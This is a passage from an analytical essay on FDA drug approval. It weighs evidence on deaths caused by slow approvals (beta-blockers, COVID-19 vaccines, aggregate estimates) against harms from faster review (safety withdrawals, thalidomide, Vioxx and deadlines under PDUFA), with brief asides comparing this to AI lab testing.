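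Senator Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman declined because he was an economist, not a pharmacologist, but he mentioned two beta-blockers, practolol and oxprenolol. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, have been the critics' standard example ever since.

The beta-blocker propranolol went on sale in the United States in 1968, three years late, and according to Marotta On Money the FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. There was clinical evidence by 1974 that beta-blockers could help prevent a second heart attack, but the FDA did not approve one for this use until 1981, when it approved timolol.

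In 1978 Wardell estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, it would have saved 70,000 lives over the seven years from 1974 to 1981, which fits Marotta On Money's claim that the FDA probably caused tens of thousands of deaths by withholding beta-blockers.

To save 10,000 lives a year, doctors would have to treat, say, 500,000 patients and cut each one's risk of dying that year by two percentage points. American doctors would have had to prescribe the drug to nearly everyone who could benefit and get results as good as those in the trials. Multiplying by seven years also assumes that the evidence available in 1974 was good enough to act on.

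The estimate is also too high if American patients had a good alternative. Propranolol was on sale throughout this period, and doctors could legally prescribe it for uses the FDA had not approved, so it was probably a reasonable substitute for many patients. But doctors were told not to give it to some people with asthma or heart failure, and practolol and oxprenolol had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs. The loss therefore fell mainly on patients who could not take propranolol.

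Marotta On Money's own defence of unapproved uses weakens its case here. It argues that doctors learn about such uses quickly and handle them well, citing a finding that these uses appeared in a standard reference work an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognised them. If so, many patients could have benefited from propranolol long before the FDA approved it for their condition.

Practolol also turned out to damage some patients' eyes and cause scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Wardell's figure is therefore more useful as an estimate for a safer drug with the same effect on the heart. Late approval of beta-blockers very probably led to American deaths, but 10,000 a year is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

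### The COVID-19 vaccines

Nobody knows which diseases Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year would have treated. The value of a vaccine in a pandemic is easier to estimate, because the disease is already killing people at a known rate. Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated what a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States.

Mulligan's simpler method is the forgone-benefit formula with a price on each life. It assumes 500,000 COVID deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them:

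*0.5 years × 500,000 deaths × 0.9 × $2.1 million = about $470 billion*

Mulligan started from a common estimate of $10 million for the value of a life and reduced it because most of those who died were old or ill. They would have had about four more years of life on average, after adjusting for poor health, compared with 19 for the general population.

The other method includes what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and travel. Mulligan assumed that a vaccine would raise private production by 3 to 10% and reduce deaths by a third to two-thirds. Deaths fall by less than 90% here because people take more risks once they have a vaccine. With these assumptions, a six-month delay costs between $680 billion and $2.05 trillion. Most of that cost is lost activity, so the total depends heavily on the 3 to 10% range, which Mulligan chose as plausible.

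Mulligan also argues that the alternatives people turn to while they wait can be harmful. Before there was a vaccine, officials closed schools, and a fifth of adults skipped or postponed medical appointments for serious problems. The FDA did not require anyone to show that these measures were safe or effective. If the alternative is harmful, the new product is worth more than a comparison with doing nothing would suggest. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on an economics blog, calls this point "rarely considered". The post also makes the better-known argument that the public undercounts people who die waiting for a good drug because they lie in an "invisible graveyard".

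The vaccines are good evidence for preparing early, but not for skipping trials. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for testing by 7 February. The FDA authorised it on 18 December, after a large trial. A $20 billion federal programme saved some of the time by paying companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Even so, companies had distributed only about 14 million doses in the United States by the end of December, so approval a few months earlier would have helped only if manufacturing had also started sooner.

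The pandemic was also an extreme case, because few drugs have so many potential users and no good substitute. Mulligan replies that such emergencies are rare but so costly that an average without them, like Peltzman's, will understate the cost of slow approval.

### Trillions of dollars and millions of deaths

Several researchers have tried to estimate the harm from delay across all medicines. According to Marotta On Money, Gieringer estimated that delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 American deaths per decade, not counting lives that might have been saved by drugs companies never developed. Gieringer thought that the FDA, by being stricter than foreign regulators, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, not all of them necessarily deaths. Gieringer warned that the data were very uncertain.

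Other estimates are in dollars. *Cost of Caution* (Sun and Philipson, 2010) tries to put a dollar value on the years of life that patients lost because of slow reviews. Tomas Philipson, who has since served as acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, co-wrote a much broader estimate in 2026 for Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group. According to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, that report found that cutting one year from the approval process could create more than $10 trillion in value.

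The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, valued the medical innovations it studied at $167.5 trillion over 30 years, or an average of $5.6 trillion a year. Nearly all of that is the value it placed on better health. If every future product arrived a year sooner, patients would eventually gain about one year of the products' combined value. That value grows as products accumulate, so a year late in the period could well be worth $10 trillion on the Chamber's figures.

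The total is therefore possible if the drugs are just as good on average when they arrive a year earlier, but that is doubtful. The FDA's own review usually takes less than a year, so most of the time saved has to come from shorter trials. Philipson wants to shorten the trials that test effectiveness, but companies also use these to find out which drugs are worth selling. If more weak drugs reach patients, the average gain per user falls.

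By a far larger estimate, about 102 million people (range 37 million to 214 million) died between 1962 and 2024 while waiting for drugs that regulators later approved. *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, a companion paper by Sinn, uses figures that nearly reproduce this total. It takes the average time from the first human trial to approval, 10.5 years, and subtracts 2.3 years for the first phase of trials, which leaves a delay of 8.2 years. It also cites an estimate that modern medicine saves about 12 million lives a year worldwide, including 4.5 million through vaccines, 3.3 million through heart treatments and 1.5 million through cancer treatments. Multiplying 12 million by 8.2 gives about 98 million.

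The estimate of an 8.2-year delay is hard to justify because it treats all testing after the first phase as wasted time. According to the success rates Sinn cites, fewer than one in five drugs that pass the first phase are eventually approved. If doctors could prescribe all of them at that point, they would not know which to choose. The estimate counts the full benefit of the successful drugs but none of the harm or wasted treatment from the failures. Even Marotta On Money, which advocates making approval voluntary, does not treat testing before sale as unnecessary.

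Sinn proposes to solve this problem by letting patients join large, cheap trials within ordinary medical care, as Britain did with its RECOVERY trial of COVID treatments. Patients would get access to new drugs while researchers collected evidence. This might well shorten the delay, but it could not recover all 8.2 years of benefit, because many patients would still receive drugs that turned out not to work.

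The figure of 12 million lives a year inflates the result even more. It covers the whole world, but the 1962 law applied only in the United States, and British patients often got new drugs years before Americans did. It also includes lives saved by vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and polio, which were in use before the law.

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so their share of the 12 million would be roughly half a million lives a year. Leaving out vaccines reduces this to about 300,000. With a two-year delay, which is closer to the lag behind Britain, the total is around 600,000 deaths instead of 102 million. Gieringer's range, extended over the same six decades, is 130,000 to 740,000. Counting only Americans reduces the total about 25-fold, while shortening the delay reduces it only about fourfold. But leaving out every foreign death probably goes too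 far, because companies plan many trials around the American market, and a delay there can hold up a drug elsewhere.

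## Safety withdrawals: what they measure and what they miss

Both sides in the drug lag dispute need some measure of the harm medicines do after they go on sale, so they can compare the harm of delaying drugs with the harm of approving them too quickly. Most often they count safety withdrawals, which are removals of approved drugs from the market because of harm discovered after approval. The count is simple and goes back decades, but it is a poor guide to how much patients suffered, and it leaves out every dangerous drug that never reached the market.

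### What counts as a withdrawal

The FDA can respond to a new risk without taking the drug off the market. It can issue a safety communication, a public notice that tells doctors and patients about the risk. It can also add a boxed warning, the strongest warning a label can carry, when it still thinks the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for some patients.

Companies also stop selling drugs that no longer make money, and these commercial withdrawals can be hard to tell from safety withdrawals. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, found 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, and classified 78 as banned by the FDA and 88 as discontinued by the manufacturer. The discontinued drugs include thiopental, an anaesthetic whose maker stopped selling it because American prisons used it in executions, and alatrofloxacin, an antibiotic that damaged the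 liver. A count of FDA bans alone would miss alatrofloxacin, but a count of all removals would include drugs like thiopental that were withdrawn for other reasons. Manufacturers often give no reason for a withdrawal, which makes some drugs impossible to classify with confidence.

Some withdrawals are mistaken, or broader than they need to be. Doxylamine, which women took for nausea in pregnancy, left the market in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects. Researchers later disproved the link, and the drug returned in 2013. Removing it probably did more harm than the drug itself. Alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, left the market in 2000 because it caused severe bowel damage, and returned two years later for women only.

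### How often harm appears after approval

Withdrawals are rare: Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, cite evidence that less than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were withdrawn. They take this as a sign that regulators have worked hard to keep harmful drugs off the market. A critic of the FDA could take it as a sign that the agency is too strict, since a regulator that approved only the safest drugs would have almost nothing to withdraw. A defender of caution could point to each withdrawn drug as one that more testing might have caught.

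Counting safety actions milder than withdrawal gives a much higher figure. Downing and colleagues, the Yale group that compared review times, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017. They found that 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety event, according to their abstract, posted on *Hot Topics*, a college library's research blog. There were 123 events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

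KQED's *Nearly a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs Had Safety Problems* names the three withdrawn drugs. Bextra, an anti-inflammatory, and Zelnorm, for irritable bowel syndrome, raised the risk of heart trouble, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection. Zelnorm returned in 2019 for women only, according to Bindel and Seifert, so even three slightly overstates how many of the 222 drugs were too dangerous for anyone.

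The Yale researchers had earlier found that most of the trials behind new approvals lasted six months or less and had fewer than 1,000 patients. Trials this short and small can miss harms that are rare or take years to develop. Larger and longer trials would help, but they would delay approval. More review time would not help much, because reviewers can only examine the evidence that exists.

Some features known at approval predicted later safety events. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the rate of these events, though the plausible range was 1.8 to 8 times. The rate was about double for biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, and for drugs with accelerated approval, which often rests on an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. It was also nearly double for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, which matters for the separate dispute over faster review.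 But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. The researchers suspected that some applications went through quickly because they contained clearer evidence of safety.

Researchers have since published newer counts, and the results depend heavily on what they include:

| New drugs | What counted as a safety action | Share with at least one | Share withdrawn for safety |
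|---|---|---|---|
| 222 approved in 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | 1.4% |
| 560 approved in 2001–2019 | The same | 23% | 1.4% |
| 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval in 2011–2020 | The same, plus other new warnings on the label | 69% | 3.8% |

The cancer figures come from *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. The 69% is high mainly because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings on drug labels. Without those, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a safety action, the same share as in the group of 560.

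Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues studied that larger group in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* to see whether a 2007 law that expanded the FDA's powers to monitor approved drugs and require further studies had made a difference. Of the drugs approved before the law took effect, 20.7% had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, though chance could explain the difference. Among drugs that had an action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The FDA may have become quicker at spotting problems, but the researchers warned that other changes over the period could also be responsible, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

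### Why the count misleads

Counting withdrawals gives a drug that injured a dozen people the same weight as one that injured thousands. Onakpoya and colleagues collected 462 products that at least one country withdrew because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Deaths were associated with 114 of the withdrawals, but the researchers could not establish how many patients the products had harmed.

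The count also doesn't show which kinds of drugs are most dangerous. Bindel and Seifert's list has 13 anti-inflammatory painkillers and 10 antibiotics from one family, but few cancer drugs, even though many cancer drugs are highly toxic. Millions of people take painkillers, so someone is more likely to notice a rare side effect. Regulators can also withdraw a painkiller more easily because doctors have plenty of others to prescribe, whereas a patient with advanced cancer may have no alternative.

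The number of withdrawals also depends on how well countries monitor side effects. In Onakpoya and colleagues' data, European countries withdrew 309 products and African countries only 63, although Africa has more countries. Only 4% of African countries had even a moderately developed system for monitoring side effects, according to World Health Organization figures cited in the study, so the lower count is not evidence that African patients had safer medicines.

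Wealthy countries have a milder version of this problem. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to have their first safety action. These drugs may be safer, but more likely, patterns of harm are slow to emerge because so few people take them. Joseph Ross, who worked on both Yale counts, told The Hospitalist that the FDA's safety communications were a sign that it was following new drugs well. On that view, a higher count partly reflects good monitoring. Similarly, an AI lab may report very few incidents because its model is safe or because its staff are not looking hard enough.

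Monitoring is also better at catching unusual harms than common ones. In 71% of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the best evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. The share was 35% for drugs launched since 2000, though that group was small. If a healthy young person's liver fails a week after starting an antibiotic, the doctor is likely to suspect the antibiotic, but if a heart patient has a heart attack while taking a heart drug, the doctor will probably blame the disease. A drug that makes a common illness slightly more common can therefore hurt many people before anyone notices, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. Even when doctors suspect a drug, they often fail to report it.

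For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first withdrawal in any country was ten years, and the median time from the first published report of harm to withdrawal was three years. The gap between launch and withdrawal appears shorter for more recent drugs, partly because the data end in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could appear in them only if a country withdrew it within eight years, so any later withdrawals are missing.

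### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the most famous case of harm that caution prevented, but it isn't counted among American withdrawals because the FDA had not approved it. The German company Grünenthal launched it in 1957 as a sedative, and women soon began taking it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that it damaged the limbs, faces and internal organs of some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and that many more died before birth.

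In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy. The 1938 law's 60-day limit still applied, and according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey had to prove within that time that the drug was unsafe. By her own account, she could also send an application back as incomplete if she explained what was missing, and she did this more than once.

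All three FDA reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so the animal tests might have made it look safer than it was. Kelsey thought many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

Early in 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not told her. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might harm a fetus, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The application was still pending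 on 30 November 1961, when Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects.

Thalidomide still harmed some Americans. Merrell had already sent it to more than 1,000 doctors, ostensibly for trials, and had told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. The FDA linked ten cases of shortened or missing limbs to these supplies, and at least seven more to thalidomide that people had obtained overseas.

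If the FDA had approved the drug in late 1960, it would probably have injured thousands of American children. The United States had more than three times the population of West Germany, so the West German rate would imply about 16,000 injured children. But West Germans had the drug for four years and Americans would have had it for about one, so a quarter of that, or 4,000, is a more reasonable rough guess.

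People dispute whether Kelsey's judgement or good luck prevented this. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) credits her professionalism, dedication and inquisitiveness, and the Los Angeles Times (2015) describes her holding out against a stream of letters and calls from the company. But much in Kelsey's own account points to luck. She had no particular reason to expect missing limbs and was "very surprised" by the news. She thought Merrell might have prepared a poor application because it took approval for granted. She found the letter about nerve damage while browsing. Merrell had agreed to state on the label that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, a kind of disclaimer the FDA had accepted before. If Merrell's paperwork had been better, thalidomide might well have gone on sale in 1961 with that disclaimer, which would not have protected women who did not yet know they were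 pregnant.

Americans were also lucky that the harm came to light abroad before Merrell satisfied the FDA. The link was hard to spot because doses that did nothing to the mother could still deform the child. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres asking about deformities and heard of cases only in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker wrongly believed the drug was already on sale across the United States, so the lack of cases outside Cincinnati seemed to rule it out as the cause.

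Still, Kelsey did not need to foresee the birth defects. She held the drug back because nobody had shown it was safe, and a reviewer who follows that rule can protect patients from dangers they haven't foreseen. But the same rule would have delayed a good sleeping pill just as long if its application had been equally careless.

### Drugs that failed in large trials

Since 1962, large trials have exposed many bad drugs before they went on sale, and these do not appear in the withdrawal count either. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in mid-stage trials. Larger trials then failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven.

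Torcetrapib, a heart drug on which Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million, could have stayed on sale for years without becoming a safety withdrawal if it had been approved on its cholesterol results. In mid-stage trials it raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. But in a trial with more than 15,000 patients, those who took it were 25% more likely than those on a placebo to have a heart attack or similar event, and 58% more likely to die. If 0.5% of such patients would normally die in a year, a million people taking torcetrapib would suffer about 2,900 extra deaths a year. Doctors would have had great difficulty noticing, because their patients were already at high risk of heart attacks and their cholesterol results would have looked excellent.

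Mid-stage trials can mislead even when they measure deaths directly. Among 399 stroke patients with bleeding in the brain, the clotting treatment recombinant factor VIIa appeared to reduce deaths and disability. In a larger trial of nearly 850 patients, about 20% died with or without the treatment, and the treated patients had more blood clots. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, lowered levels of a protein linked to the disease, but patients' thinking worsened more on it than on a placebo.

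The FDA handpicked these cases from a larger pool, and it acknowledges that they do not show how often mid-stage results mislead. It also had a motive for publishing them, because the report came out in January 2017, when several people who had criticised the FDA for moving too slowly were candidates to lead it, according to BioPharma Dive. A fair accounting would include the drugs that passed their large trials, because patients had to wait years for those trials to confirm what the mid-stage results had suggested.

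Companies might also have run some of the large trials even if the FDA hadn't required them, if only to convince doctors. The CoStar stent, a drug-coated tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery, is better evidence in the FDA's favor because its maker was already selling it in the European Union. Regulators there had approved it after a small study, and doctors used it widely. The FDA insisted on a large trial, which enrolled 1,700 patients. Within eight months, 11% of the patients with a CoStar stent had a re-narrowed artery, a heart attack or a heart-related death, compared with 6.9% of those with a rival stent already on the market.

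## Whether faster drug review caused more harm

For twenty years, critics and defenders of the FDA argued about what would happen if the agency reviewed drugs faster. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) then let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Approvals soon took much less time, so researchers could check whether the drugs approved afterwards did more harm.

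Under the law, reviews became shorter, the FDA hired more reviewers, and staff came under pressure to finish each review by a particular date. Reviewers may miss problems when a review is short, but a larger staff may catch more of them. Reviewers may also settle the last difficult questions too quickly as a deadline approaches. If short reviews are dangerous in themselves, drugs approved quickly should cause more harm whether or not a deadline was near, whereas harm from deadline pressure should be concentrated in drugs approved just before the date.

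### Fees in return for deadlines

In 1993 a company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data, according to *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005). By 2004 the fee was $573,500, and companies also paid yearly fees for their factories and products. The money went largely on staff. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012).

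In return, the FDA agreed to respond to 90% of applications on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, though Congress later cut the twelve months to ten. The FDA could meet its deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a list of deficiencies to fix before trying again. Final approval can therefore come long after the deadline.

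The 1962 law set a 180-day limit on reviews, but drugs approved between 1987 and 1992 took an average of 28 months. After 1992, however, missing the deadlines could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, which it needed to pay its reviewers.

Between 1991 and 2002, approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. They had already been falling by 1.7% a year before the law, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, estimated that they would have reached 20.4 months without it. The law's share of the fall is therefore

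*(20.4 − 14.2) ÷ (24.2 − 14.2) = 62%*

or roughly two-thirds. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

This estimate depends on the old trend continuing, and it does not separate the effect of hiring from that of the deadlines, because the law introduced both together. Hiring probably mattered a lot. In Carpenter and colleagues' analysis, each extra employee at the drug centre was associated with a 0.1% higher chance that the FDA would approve a pending drug in a given month, which adds up to a large effect over a thousand employees.

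### Years of life gained and lost

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) is the best-known attempt to weigh the law's benefits against its harms. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs the FDA approved under the law that later left the market for safety reasons. By these estimates, the law's benefits clearly outweighed its harms.

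The estimated gain is not a count of patients who lived longer. Philipson and colleagues worked out how much later each drug would have gone on sale without the law, then used its sales to put a dollar value on the earlier start. Companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion in profits. Patients gained $7 billion to $20 billion in consumer surplus, the value of the drugs to them beyond what they paid. The researchers then converted the total into years of life by assuming that one year is worth $100,000:

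*$14 billion ÷ $100,000 = 140,000 years*

*$31 billion ÷ $100,000 = 310,000 years*

So a third to a half of the "years of life" are company profits, which help patients only if companies spend them on finding better drugs. Without the profits, the gain is 70,000 to 200,000 years, which is still more than the loss. The assumed value of a year of life makes a bigger difference. In the 2005 version, Philipson and colleagues also tried $300,000. At that value, $14 billion is worth only about 47,000 years, so at the low end the gain about equals the loss.

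Philipson and colleagues called 56,000 an "extreme upper bound" on the harm from nine drugs that the FDA approved between 1997 and 2001. They assumed that the agency would have refused all nine without the law, that none of the nine helped anyone, and that everyone who died would otherwise have lived a normal lifespan. All three assumptions are unfavourable to the law. One of the nine was alosetron, the bowel drug that returned to the market in 2002 because it helped some patients.

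But the calculation was not really an upper bound, because it counted only the 3,252 deaths reported for the nine drugs in the FDA's voluntary reporting system. It left out unreported deaths, which made up most of the total, and some 16,000 reported hospitalisations that did not end in death.

Philipson and colleagues also compared withdrawals before and after the law. In both periods, about 2 to 3% of new drugs left the market for safety reasons, and they left about equally quickly. The researchers acknowledge that this test would probably have missed a real change because withdrawals are so rare.

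### What Vioxx does to the calculation

Vioxx was one of the nine drugs. Merck applied to sell it as an arthritis painkiller in November 1998, the FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a link to heart attacks emerged. The voluntary reports that Philipson and colleagues used included 1,349 deaths from Vioxx.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and several colleagues estimated the harm in a different way in 2005. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, to compare heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and patients taking similar painkillers. They then applied the difference to all the Vioxx that American doctors had prescribed. They concluded that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, of which about 44% would have been fatal. Philipson and colleagues had calculated that each death cost an average of 16.2 years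 of life, so the two methods give very different totals:

| | Voluntary reports | Graham's low estimate | Graham's high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Years of life lost | 21,815 | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Value at $100,000 a year | $2.2 billion | $62.7 billion | $99.8 billion |
| Value at $300,000 a year | $6.5 billion | $188 billion | $299 billion |

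Economists usually discount later losses, counting them for less than immediate ones. Graham's estimates imply that Vioxx did between $32 billion and $232 billion of harm, discounted back to 1992. Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the gain from the entire law was $31 billion. Subtracting Vioxx's harm from that gain leaves a net loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion.

The $1 billion figure favors the law because it discounts the harm at 9% a year. At 3%, the rate used to calculate the $31 billion gain, the harm from Vioxx is at least $49 billion and the net loss is at least $18 billion.

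The FDA disputed Graham's estimate. Sandra Kweder, a senior official there, said these were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model and its assumptions. Nobody could name the 38,720 people, but the same is true of the patients who gained from faster approval, and Philipson's estimate relies on at least as many assumptions.

A fairer objection is that patients at one health plan may not have been typical of everyone who took the drug, but the result does not depend on Graham's estimate being exactly right. For some kinds of drugs, about 94% of bad reactions go unreported. If the same was true of deaths from Vioxx, about 22,500 people died and 364,000 years of life were lost, which is still more than the law's highest estimated gain.

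It is much less clear that the law was responsible for Vioxx. Without it, the FDA might well have approved the drug later. Suppose the law brought Vioxx to market six months sooner, about the average effect that Berndt and colleagues found, and that Merck would have withdrawn it on the same date. The law would then be responsible for only about a tenth of the drug's five years on sale. On Graham's figures, that share comes to roughly 63,000 to 100,000 years of life lost, less than even the low estimate of 140,000 years gained.

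Whether the law did more good than harm therefore depends mainly on whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market or found the danger early enough for a strong warning. A slower review could have done so if reviewers lacked time to follow up a worrying result, but probably not if the evidence came only from trials and patients after approval.

Even so, Vioxx shows how a rare mistake can outweigh years of good decisions. Philipson and colleagues' most favourable estimate in 2005 was a gain of $109 million for each new drug. At that rate, it would take about 450 new drugs to offset the $49 billion of harm from Vioxx. The FDA approved 222 new drugs between 2001 and 2010, so 450 would be about twenty years of approvals.

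### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA's approvals bunched in the two months before its review deadlines. About 7% of the drugs approved in those months later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 1.9% of drugs approved at other times. But the researchers found no link between the length of a review and later problems. This suggests that the danger came from rushing approvals to meet a deadline rather than from short reviews.

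The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted to leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA's records missed some too. The corrected data covered drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

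That is about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in rates, but with so few drugs, a few corrections can change the result a lot. The original figures implied that drugs approved near the deadline were almost five times as likely as others to have a serious problem, and the corrected figures imply they were three times as likely.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They calculated the chance that the FDA would approve a pending drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it was much lower again by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the chance peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve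 months. After Congress changed the deadline to ten months, the chance rose sharply in the tenth month. It is hard to explain this shift by anything other than the deadline.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treated, how new the drug was, its priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved within two months of the deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. But so few drugs were withdrawn that the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 32.

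Drugs approved just before the deadline may have had more problems because reviewers spend longest on the drugs that worry them, as may have happened in the Tufts figures, rather than because the deadline affected anyone's judgement. To try to rule this out, Carpenter and colleagues also compared these drugs with ones approved after reviews of similar length before 1992, when there was no such deadline, and the drugs approved just before the deadline still had more problems. If difficult drugs take longer to review, drugs approved after the deadline should also have had more problems than the rest, but the 2008 study found no link between longer reviews and later problems.

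FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs and still contained clear errors. After correcting the data and making further adjustments, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They had an interest in defending their employer, but their objection is plausible because a result that depends on so few drugs can easily disappear when researchers reclassify some of them.

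The Yale researchers, who had no part in this dispute, found that the rate of safety events nearly doubled for drugs approved close to the deadline. Their finding is a useful check, though not a fully independent one, because their study included some of the same drugs. It still makes a moderate effect of deadlines more likely than either a sevenfold increase or no effect.

### How a deadline could lead to mistakes

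A deadline could change the decision even if every reviewer is competent and careful. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, set out a mathematical model in which a regulator watches evidence about a drug build up. At first the regulator has only a rough guess about how good the drug is. If *s* is the variance of that guess, a measure of how far off it may be, and *σ²* measures how noisy the evidence is, the variance after time *t* is

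*1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)*

This gets smaller as *t* grows, so waiting always makes the regulator more certain about the drug's quality. Waiting also reveals more about the drug's side effects, but it delays the benefit of a good drug. The regulator approves the drug once the evidence is good enough that waiting for more is no longer worthwhile.

A reward for meeting a deadline makes approval more attractive just before the date. Suppose the regulator normally approves a drug once its expected net benefit reaches 10 on some scale, and the reward lowers this threshold to 6 in the last week before the deadline. A drug that scores 7 would be approved that week, but would have to wait if it reached the same score a week after the deadline. In the model, the number of drugs the regulator wrongly approves rises with the size of the reward, and the rise can be exponential. A deadline can also make review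 times less predictable, even though it shortens them on average.

The FDA had a strong incentive to decide before the deadline. A missed deadline was certain and easy to count, while a mistake about safety might not be discovered for years. Once the deadline had passed, the FDA also had much less reason to hurry, because the drug could no longer count towards its 90% target.

In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for the final stages of a review. Reviewers normally settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, at the end of the process, and the inspectors worried that deadlines encouraged them to "rush to finalize" it. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult outside experts about a drug once it had deadlines. They found weaker evidence that it consulted them least often for drugs approved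 just before a deadline, since the link was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

If the problem is mainly that reviewers rush as deadlines approach, the FDA could give them a few more weeks on difficult drugs, without losing fees, instead of slowing every review. It began to follow the deadlines less strictly in the spring of 2008. Testers at an AI lab could face the same pressure if the lab announces a launch date before they have finished.

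### Whether short reviews are dangerous in themselves

Two economic studies published in 2008 reached different conclusions about whether drugs with shorter reviews caused more harm. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* linked faster reviews to more serious side effects. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* found no significant link.

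Both studies used the FDA's voluntary reports, so both had the under-reporting that made Philipson's estimate for Vioxx too low. Under-reporting can bias the comparison between fast and slow reviews, because doctors probably report a larger share of bad reactions for new and unusual drugs than for familiar ones. The FDA also gives its fastest reviews to important drugs for serious diseases, and patients with those diseases are more likely to die or go to hospital whatever they take. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but reasonable ways of doing so can lead to opposite answers.

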